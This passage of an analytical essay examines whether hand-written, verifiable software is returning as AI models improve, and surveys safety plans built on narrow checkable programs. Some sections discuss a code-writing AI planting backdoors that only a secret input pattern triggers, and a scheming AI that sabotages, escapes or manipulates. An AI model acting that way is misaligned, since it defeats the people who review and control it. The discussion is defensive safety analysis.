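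The two scores are also useful for different purposes. A buyer needs the score with the software they will use, while researchers have to hold the software fixed to find out whether a newer model needs less help. OpenAI objected to the standard harness in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent with it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI argued a benchmark always measures a model together with its technical setup, and that ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons fair. On the standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra gained 7.6 points over its predecessor, which narrowed the adapter's advantage from 37.2 points to 29.7. This only slightly supports the temporary reading, because the adapter score had almost no room to rise.

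Reki, the second-place contest entry, is an example of domain-specific help. It gave pictures of the game to a small open model, Gemma-4-31B, and added hard-coded rules for choosing where to click when the model needed a fallback. According to ARC Prize, the rules favored small, button-like shapes in rare colors. Such rules make sense for a model that might otherwise click at random, but a model that already completes every game doesn't need them.

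The most interesting result for the dispute may be ARC Prize's finding that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. In one game it noted the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms. Marcus (2026), who had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI systems that build symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Marcus added that the key question is how robust the ability is.

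Sutton told Sequoia Capital that no system in the field learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Javed narrowed this claim to models with concepts the system discovered for itself. Astra appears to learn such models and plan with them when it plays in small artificial worlds, although what it learns does not change its weights.

This supports the use of symbols more strongly than it supports hand-built systems. The program that plays is still a very large neural network, and it makes new rules for each game instead of using rules written by an engineer. In the setup with the best scores, the adapter also preserves the model's reasoning in an opaque form, so people cannot read everything the model relies on.

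### Taking hand-made structure out of agents

Raykar's examples come from coding agents themselves. Early tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot divided a project's code into pieces, picked those that seemed relevant to a request and put them in the prompt before the model began. Newer ones, including Codex and Claude Code, let the model search the code and decide what to read. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 Codex, the standing instructions for its command-line tool shrank from about 300 lines to about 100. Claude Code's instructions also shrank, and Anthropic removed a tool for making several edits at once.

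These changes are the most direct evidence for a temporary revival. Engineers wrote instructions for how they thought the work should be done, then removed some of them as the models improved. The robot experiments also support this, since newer models that were given a chance to practice did not need many of the human-made functions that earlier ones had needed.

Raykar chose examples that illustrate the bitter lesson, so they make the history look more one-sided than it is. Raykar acknowledges that a better model sometimes leads developers to replace one hand-made workflow with another, and expects some structure to last, such as software that retries failed steps or, like the ARC-AGI-3 adapter, condenses long histories. Developers have mostly been removing assumptions about how to do a task, while keeping or adding software that helps the model remember and act reliably.

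Raykar's other exception covers simple, self-contained decisions, such as classifying items or matching similar address records. The repair-routing program probably belongs in this group. In these cases the code replaces a general model rather than guiding its reasoning, so a better model removes the need for the code only if using that model directly is also affordable.

Suppose a program costs $S$ in model use and $H$ in human work to build and then almost nothing to run, while a general model costs $g$ per case. The program pays for itself after

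$$N = \frac{S + H}{g}$$

cases. With $S$ at $20, $g$ at 5 cents and no human work, that is 400 cases. If computation then becomes ten times cheaper, $S$ falls to $2 and $g$ to half a cent, and the answer is still 400. Cheaper models make the program cheaper to write as well.

If the program also needs $1,000 of human work to specify and review it, it pays off after 20,400 cases at the old prices and 200,400 at the new ones. As prices fall, programs that need a lot of human review and handle few cases will therefore stop paying off. The exception is work where people would have to check the general model's answers too, because the cost of that checking doesn't fall with the price of computation either.

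### Whether intelligence is too detailed for explicit code

Sutton's claim that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" suggests a limit that cheap labor can't remove. Brains and large neural networks are the only things known to show broad intelligence, and both are enormous collections of parts adjusted to work together. Nobody has produced similar intelligence from a list of readable rules. Weng, for example, doubts that pure Python code could solve ImageNet, the photograph benchmark, without a neural network.

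This isn't a limit on what Python can express, because a trained image network consists of numbers and simple arithmetic that someone could copy into a Python file. Length isn't the obstacle either. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has about 25 million weights, and Axiom's agents have already written a formal proof with more lines than that.

The hard part is finding the right numbers. Gradient descent uses a batch of photographs to calculate, for each of the 25 million weights, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the error. An agent that edits a program and reruns it mostly learns whether that edit helped. It can inspect the failures, but when recognition depends on millions of faint clues, no single failure shows which line to fix. Even if an agent found 25 million interdependent numbers, the result would be no easier to read than the network, so the added labor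 would not bring back the benefits of explicit code.

The objection is much weaker for narrow tasks. In the podcast, Sutton and Javed base their case for continual learning on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Every system is therefore an approximation and has to keep changing as it encounters new parts of the world. This is a reason to doubt that Cyc could ever have been finished, and it applies equally to a network that stops learning. It hardly applies to Breakout, because the game has no new parts to encounter.

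Many useful tasks lie between Breakout and ImageNet, and for these a mixture of explicit code and a neural network may work. In chess, explicit code can do the search. Agents could also write a thousand small functions that detect features of a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops or whether pawns shelter the king. A network would combine these features and learn whatever they miss. Researchers could measure how small that network can become before the program plays worse. Similar tests on other tasks would let them estimate how much of each task's complexity is irreducible.

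Some tasks may have no readable program. If so, nobody will fully explain the networks that perform them, because an explanation complete enough to reproduce a network's behavior would itself be a readable program.

### What to expect as models improve

The readings lead to different expectations.

| Reading | Expected as models improve | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vindication | General models write better specialist code, and systems built to write one kind of code fall behind | A code-writing system with built-in domain knowledge keeps its lead through several generations of general models |
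| Reversal | Explicit programs take over more tasks from networks, including some in perception and handling objects | Programs still lose those tasks after large increases in agent labor |
| Limited revival | Programs improve where rules are compact and feedback is clear, and gain little elsewhere | A readable program matches networks at recognizing photographs, or networks win back tasks like scheduling |
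| Temporary revival | General models match the programs in accuracy, speed and total cost, and owners retire the programs | Owners keep their programs and order new ones after better models appear |

So far, the evidence best fits the view that the bitter lesson holds for how AI systems are built, with a limited revival of hand-built and specialized systems among those that are run. Sutton himself qualifies the first point, since general learners owe much of their skill to human writing. The case that the revival is temporary is strong for instructions that guide a model through its work, but weak for programs that make the same small decision millions of times.

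In AAArena, the programming contest benchmark, switching to a stronger model helped more than tripling a weaker model's budget. This also counts against the idea that cheap labor is the main cause of the change. If this pattern holds elsewhere, explicit programs are returning mainly because general models have become more capable, and these programs will win at more tasks as the models improve, not as the number of agents increases.

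A company can test which reading applies to its own work whenever a new model appears. It can run three systems on the same unseen cases: the old program, a new program written by the new model, and the new model acting directly. For each, it can record accuracy, delay and total cost, including human review. If the new program does best, the company should replace the old one and keep having models write specialized programs. If the model acting directly does best on all three measures, the company no longer needs the specialized program.

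## Directing AI labor toward auditable narrow software

Even where a general model could do a job, people may prefer a small program because they can check the program. Some AI safety researchers would therefore use cheap AI labor to replace opaque systems with narrow software whose behavior people can verify. Their plans differ in what people would verify, and most still need a powerful general model to build the software.

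### An opaque builder and a readable program

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, set out the idea in the online essay that supplied the earlier homeopathy example. People who receive an answer from a neural network can check the answer, examine the network, or rely on the process that trained it. Checking every answer removes much of the benefit of automation, and nobody understands large networks or their training well enough to trust either fully. Skalse suggests another route:

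1. Developers train an opaque language model in the usual way.
2. The model writes a readable program for one job.
3. People verify the program.
4. The program does the job, and the model takes no part.

People can't check some answers the way they check a mathematical proof. Someone who wants to know whether a chess move is good, for example, must trust the player or be a strong player. Under Skalse's proposal, the network would write a chess program instead of choosing moves. People who had checked the program could then trust its moves without trusting the network.

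The comparison with proof somewhat overstates how much can be verified. Lean checks a proof against an exact theorem, but no exact statement captures good chess or good medical advice, so people can verify only the properties they have managed to write down.

Medical advice shows how much that covers. If a language model advises patients directly, its developer can train it to avoid homeopathy and hire testers to trick it, but can't try every prompt. Suppose the model instead writes a program $f$ that takes a patient's record $x$ and picks a treatment from a list $A$ of 400 approved ones. Reviewers then want to establish that

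$$f(x) \in A \quad \text{for every possible record } x.$$

They can do this by confirming that the program can only output entries from the list. A pharmacist can read the list in an hour or two and check that it contains no homeopathy.

Other guarantees are weaker than they look. It might be possible to prove that the program never recommends penicillin when the record shows an allergy to it, but the proof would not establish that the record is accurate.

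It is harder still to verify that a treatment will help the patient. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that without a model of the world, people can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, not what the outputs will cause. Their medical example calls for a model of human physiology and disease. A guarantee that a system will never recommend homeopathy is easier to verify because it concerns only the system's outputs and needs no such model.

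### Whether writing a program is easier than interpreting a network

A commenter on Skalse's essay supported the proposal by arguing that writing a readable program that does a job as well as a trained network can't be harder than fully interpreting the network. A complete, readable account of how the network works would itself be such a program. Writing a program may be much easier than interpretation, because the writer can choose a different method from the network's.

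The argument holds if whoever writes the new program can also study the network, and if "interpretation" means an account of the network complete enough to run as a program. Many researchers want less. Finding the part of a network that becomes active when the model lies is useful for safety, even though it is far from a program that could replace the model. This limited kind of interpretation could succeed where writing a whole new program fails.

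In the bin-packing case described earlier, Herrmann and Pallez seem to have found it easier to write a clear rule of their own than to work out what FunSearch's rule c14 did. But they had already learned from FunSearch's rules, so the case doesn't show that they could have skipped interpreting them.

The argument also does not establish whether either problem can be solved. A new program provides no information about the old network, and the verified program provides no protection if a company keeps using the network because it performs slightly better.

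### Objections and replies

Skalse doesn't know whether a readable program could do a chief executive's job. The commenter doubted that anyone would ever fully explain the strongest chess networks, because at some point the only explanation for a move is that it works well on average. Skalse replied that such explanations can be acceptable. For example, people can understand the advice to start a maze from the end even if they can't say why it works. A program made of many such rules would count as interpretable if each rule were intelligible.

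That reply is convincing for a short list of rules but less so for thousands, because rules that are clear individually can interact in ways nobody expects.

Another commenter objected that only a machine with general intelligence could write a readable program with general intelligence, so the proposal would need the system it was meant to make safe. Skalse accepted the premise and replied that the aim is to get trustworthy software out of a system people don't trust. The objection is also weak for narrow programs, because coding agents already write them.

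People still have to trust the AI that writes the software to some extent. Skalse concedes that they must at least be able to get it to write code without backdoors they can't detect. Testing is a poor defense against such backdoors. If a program misbehaves only when 40 particular bits of its input match a secret pattern, a million random tests would have about a one in a million chance of triggering the fault. Reviewers would have to read the code or try to prove that no input produces the forbidden behavior.

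Skalse expects this to be easier than making a fully independent AI safe, because a model can write software without lasting goals of its own. That may be true of a short program, but it is less obvious for projects as large as the Fermat proof.

Skalse also expects that competitive systems will often need some opaque components. Their effect on the system's guarantees depends on where they are. A network that reads medical notes can't break the guarantee about the list of treatments, because the program always chooses from the list, no matter what the network outputs. If the network made the final choice, the guarantee would no longer hold. Designers can therefore keep some strong guarantees by putting readable code between the opaque components and the system's final output.

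### Related plans and what they would verify

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification.

 

They would have AI discover the necessary knowledge, turn it into code and find the proof. People would control the specification, and AI would never write the proof checker. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of Python.

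Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed code will generally be ordinary software rather than a neural network. Networks are good at learning, but the two argue that once training has found a good method, such software can carry it out just as efficiently. They worry that a model may need general intelligence before it can write everything it has learned as code, so they propose having another AI examine the trained network and extract its methods instead.

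The plan also covers hardware, so chips, drones and DNA synthesizers would not operate without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue from a theorem of Kurt Gödel that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable AI may find. But the theorem applies to exact statements about a mathematical model, and the model may not match the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and notes that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant.

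Dalrymple and colleagues build that uncertainty into their plan, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- **A world model** predicts what the AI's outputs will cause.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For a machine that makes DNA, the specification would forbid sequences useful for producing pathogens, and the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The guarantee can be only as good as that model. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

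$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in 10,000, that is about 90 percent for 1,000 steps and 37 percent for 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for short periods and switching to a simple backup when observations contradict the model, and this decline is a reason to do both.

Unlike Skalse's essay, their plan allows the system that chooses actions to remain opaque. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well, so they argue that people may find a model of the world easier to understand than a skilled policy. But Google's four-term scheduling rule is a policy, and it is far simpler than a realistic model of the jobs in its data centers. Whether people should try to make the world model or the policy readable therefore depends on the domain.

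Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, relies more on how AI systems are organized than on proof. In his plan, comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform a limited task, and developing new services is itself one of the services. Individual components can be opaque, but developers control them by limiting their information, resources and tasks, and by having independent systems check their work. Drexler acknowledges that a group of such services could start to behave like a single agent with goals nobody intended, even if each one seems safe alone.

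Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed cognitive emulation in 2023. The company wanted to build AI systems that solve problems through humanlike steps people can follow, have known limits on their abilities, and rely as little as possible on processes nobody understands. People would check the system's reasoning, whereas in Skalse's proposal they check a finished program.

| Plan | What to build | What people verify | What can stay opaque |
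|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse's proposal | A readable program for each job | The program | The model that wrote it |
| Provably safe systems | Code with proofs, and hardware that demands them | The specification and the proof checker | The search for code and proofs |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A world model, a specification and a verifier | The world model and the specification | The system that chooses actions |
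| Comprehensive AI services | Many services with limited tasks | Each service's limits and results | The inside of each service |
| Cognitive emulation | Systems that reason in humanlike steps | The reasoning and its limits | As little as possible |

### Where the plans stand in 2026

The clearest practical test of guaranteed safe AI is a £59 million project at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The project originally set aside £18 million to develop specialized machine learning, but ARIA canceled that part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, who then directed the project, explained that general models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. Sutton's claim about how to build AI thus held even in a project devoted to verified software. ARIA moved the money to tools for modeling and proof, which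 any strong model can use.

The project's goals have also changed. It had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 its new director, Nora Ammann, thought timely international agreement less likely and had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity (*Safeguarded AI*). An earlier US defense project had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. But the work needed for proofs grew quickly with the system's size, an obstacle ARIA hopes AI will remove.

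The latest funding call, described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs of its most important properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system. The project ends in late 2027 and has not yet shown how well the approach works outside computer security.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has advanced unevenly. In 2023 they said the two hardest steps were writing code to a specification and proving it correct. The Fermat and finite-groups projects have since shown that agents can write very large proofs. Neither project dealt with specifications for human safety or with hardware that rejects unproved code.

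Comprehensive AI services is a way of organizing AI and doesn't belong to any single project. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a review written four years after his original report, Drexler found that the general picture still fit well, although language models had developed very differently from what he had expected. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticizes the original report for neglecting foundation models, large models that developers train once and adapt to many tasks. These models make it less natural to train a separate system for each service. In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler puts more weight on combining models into structured workflows and expects AI to write more and more code together with its proofs.

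### How to spend AI labor

Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended) discusses which work to give AI first. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. People often trust a colleague's research partly because they know the colleague is trying to do it well. They have less evidence that an AI is trying to do its work well, so they need better ways to judge the work itself.

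Some work can be scored numerically, and some resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics help people settle disagreements. To evaluate conceptual work, such as philosophy or overall safety strategy, people can do little except think and argue, and Carlsmith considers their record at this fairly weak. He would therefore automate research that experiments or formal methods can check, then use the results to improve the evaluation of conceptual work.

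This order favors narrow software with exact specifications. It also favors tools that help people check other software, such as programs that plant faults, search for counterexamples or simplify code. But choosing the specification is often conceptual work. For example, an experiment can estimate how often a medical program will miss a disease, but someone still has to decide how many missed cases are acceptable.

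The order matters even more if the AI might be scheming, which means secretly pursuing power while appearing cooperative. Carlsmith would prefer not to use such a system at all. If people did use one, they would need checks strong enough to catch sabotage, ways to get its full effort, and controls that prevent it from escaping or manipulating anyone. A proof checker helps only with catching sabotage.

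Carlsmith's practical warnings also apply to narrow software. Researchers may have too little time, computing power or relevant data, or may not do the tedious work of adapting AI to the task. Cheap labor doesn't help if AI companies use nearly all of it to make models more capable.

### Who would pay for narrow software

Drexler argued in 2019 that businesses have little reason to want general agents, because customers pay for particular services. One critic replied that many people would pay a great deal for an agent that could earn them money with little supervision. General models have also made it convenient for companies to sell one product for many jobs.

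Companies that sell general models may have little reason to encourage customers to replace them. At five cents a case, a customer with a million cases a year pays $50,000 annually for a general model. In the previous section's example, having a model write a program instead cost $20. The customer comes out ahead even after paying for a careful review, but the seller loses most of its revenue from that customer.

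The likeliest private buyers are therefore companies with huge numbers of similar decisions, and those that would be liable for a serious mistake. Verified software for a small customer is harder to finance, because the first specification and its tools cost so much. Dalrymple and colleagues expect later systems to be much cheaper to verify, since they can reuse both. If the shared work costs $S$, ordinary testing costs $E$ per system and verification with the shared tools costs $v$ per system, verification becomes cheaper after

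$$N = \frac{S}{E-v}$$

systems. Suppose the shared work costs $2 million, testing costs $200,000 and verification costs $40,000. Then verification pays off from the thirteenth system. No buyer with one system would pay for the shared work alone, but an industry group or a public agency such as ARIA might.

Regulation could create more demand. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug approval, where companies invest heavily in trials because they can't sell a drug without them. Under the plan, powerful hardware would run code only with a proof that the code met public safety standards. Nearly every country that makes or operates the hardware would have to cooperate, so ARIA's doubts about international agreement are a serious problem for the plan.

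Governments could start by setting requirements for the software they buy. A city that orders software to route emergency repairs could require a frozen program, a public list of things the program must never do, and proofs that the city's own staff can check. The city would also need evidence that the proofs apply to the version in use. Ammann notes that a proof has value only if other people are willing to rely on it, and suggests methods that could let a company prove a property without revealing confidential details.

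A badly written rule could reward useless proofs. A supplier could prove that its program never crashes without proving that it sends reports of gas leaks to qualified crews. The buyer therefore has to write the list of required properties, or at least have independent experts write it. Dalrymple and colleagues see public debate about such specifications as a benefit of their plan, because outsiders can challenge the assumptions before anyone uses the system.

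### The general builder is still there

Verifying a program limits only that program's behavior. The model that wrote it can still help a criminal, be stolen, or act dangerously while it works. Drexler acknowledges that systems able to develop any service could also develop risky general agents, and he expects someone to build such agents unless others actively prevent it.

One response is to limit what the builder knows and can do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that learns only mathematics and computer science and can act only by sending statements to a proof checker. It would know little about people and have few ways to affect them. But ARIA now expects to use general models, and Anthropic's general-purpose Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Developers can still restrict such a model's network access and tools, but they can't easily remove what it knows.

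Narrow software can reduce the damage a general model could do. A verified firewall at a water plant, for example, may withstand attacks by AI as well as by people. Using narrow software instead of general agents for routine jobs also means that fewer agents have access to money, machinery or private records. Neither measure makes the remaining general models safe, and Carlsmith argues that limits on how fast developers increase AI capabilities would still be extremely important even with automated safety research.

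### Choosing a domain

Before asking an agent to write any code, an organization should answer five questions to decide whether the job suits this approach.

1. **Can people write the specification?** Specialists list what the program must do and must never do, then independently judge 50 difficult cases. If they often disagree, or keep adding exceptions, the job isn't ready. They may still be able to specify a smaller part of it.

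2. **Is the possible harm bounded?** The organization should consider the worst command the program could issue, including one caused by false input. It can reduce the harm with a spending limit, a physical stop or a human decision before anything irreversible happens.

3. **Can someone check the result independently?** The builder must not control the proof checker, the hidden tests or the expected answers. People should also confirm that the check catches faults they have planted.

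4. **Is the performance loss acceptable?** Suppose a repair-routing program handles a million requests a year, and each wrong assignment costs $3. If the program makes one more mistake per hundred requests than a neural network, it costs an extra $30,000 a year. Suppose verification also prevents an accident that would cost $5 million and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year. That is worth $100,000 a year, so the company should accept up to about 3.3 extra mistakes per hundred.

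5. **Can it operate without the builder?** The organization should disconnect the original model for a month and have its own engineers, or a different model, repair a planted fault. If the program needs the builder to handle ordinary cases, the builder is still part of the system, and people have to verify it too.

The table gives rough answers for five jobs.

| Job | Specification | Bounded harm | Independent check | Performance loss | Works without the builder |
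|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall for a water plant | Yes, a list of permitted connections | Yes, with manual controls at the plant | Proof checker and hired attackers | Small | Yes |
| Routing repair requests | Mostly | Yes, if people handle suspected gas leaks | Hidden cases and proofs of safety limits | Probably small | Yes |
| Warning about known drug interactions | Yes, from an approved list | Partly, since a doctor still decides | Pharmacists and the list | Small for listed drugs | Yes, between updates |
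| Identifying objects in photographs | No, only labeled examples | Depends on the use | Hidden photographs | Large without a neural network | Yes |
| Running a company | No | No | Mostly by waiting for results | Unknown | Doubtful |

When a job fails one of these tests, the organization can often choose a narrower job. For example, a hospital can list the drugs no one should take together, even though it can't completely specify good medical advice. A program can then check every prescription against that list, whether the prescription comes from a doctor or a language model, and block a dangerous combination until a pharmacist has reviewed it.
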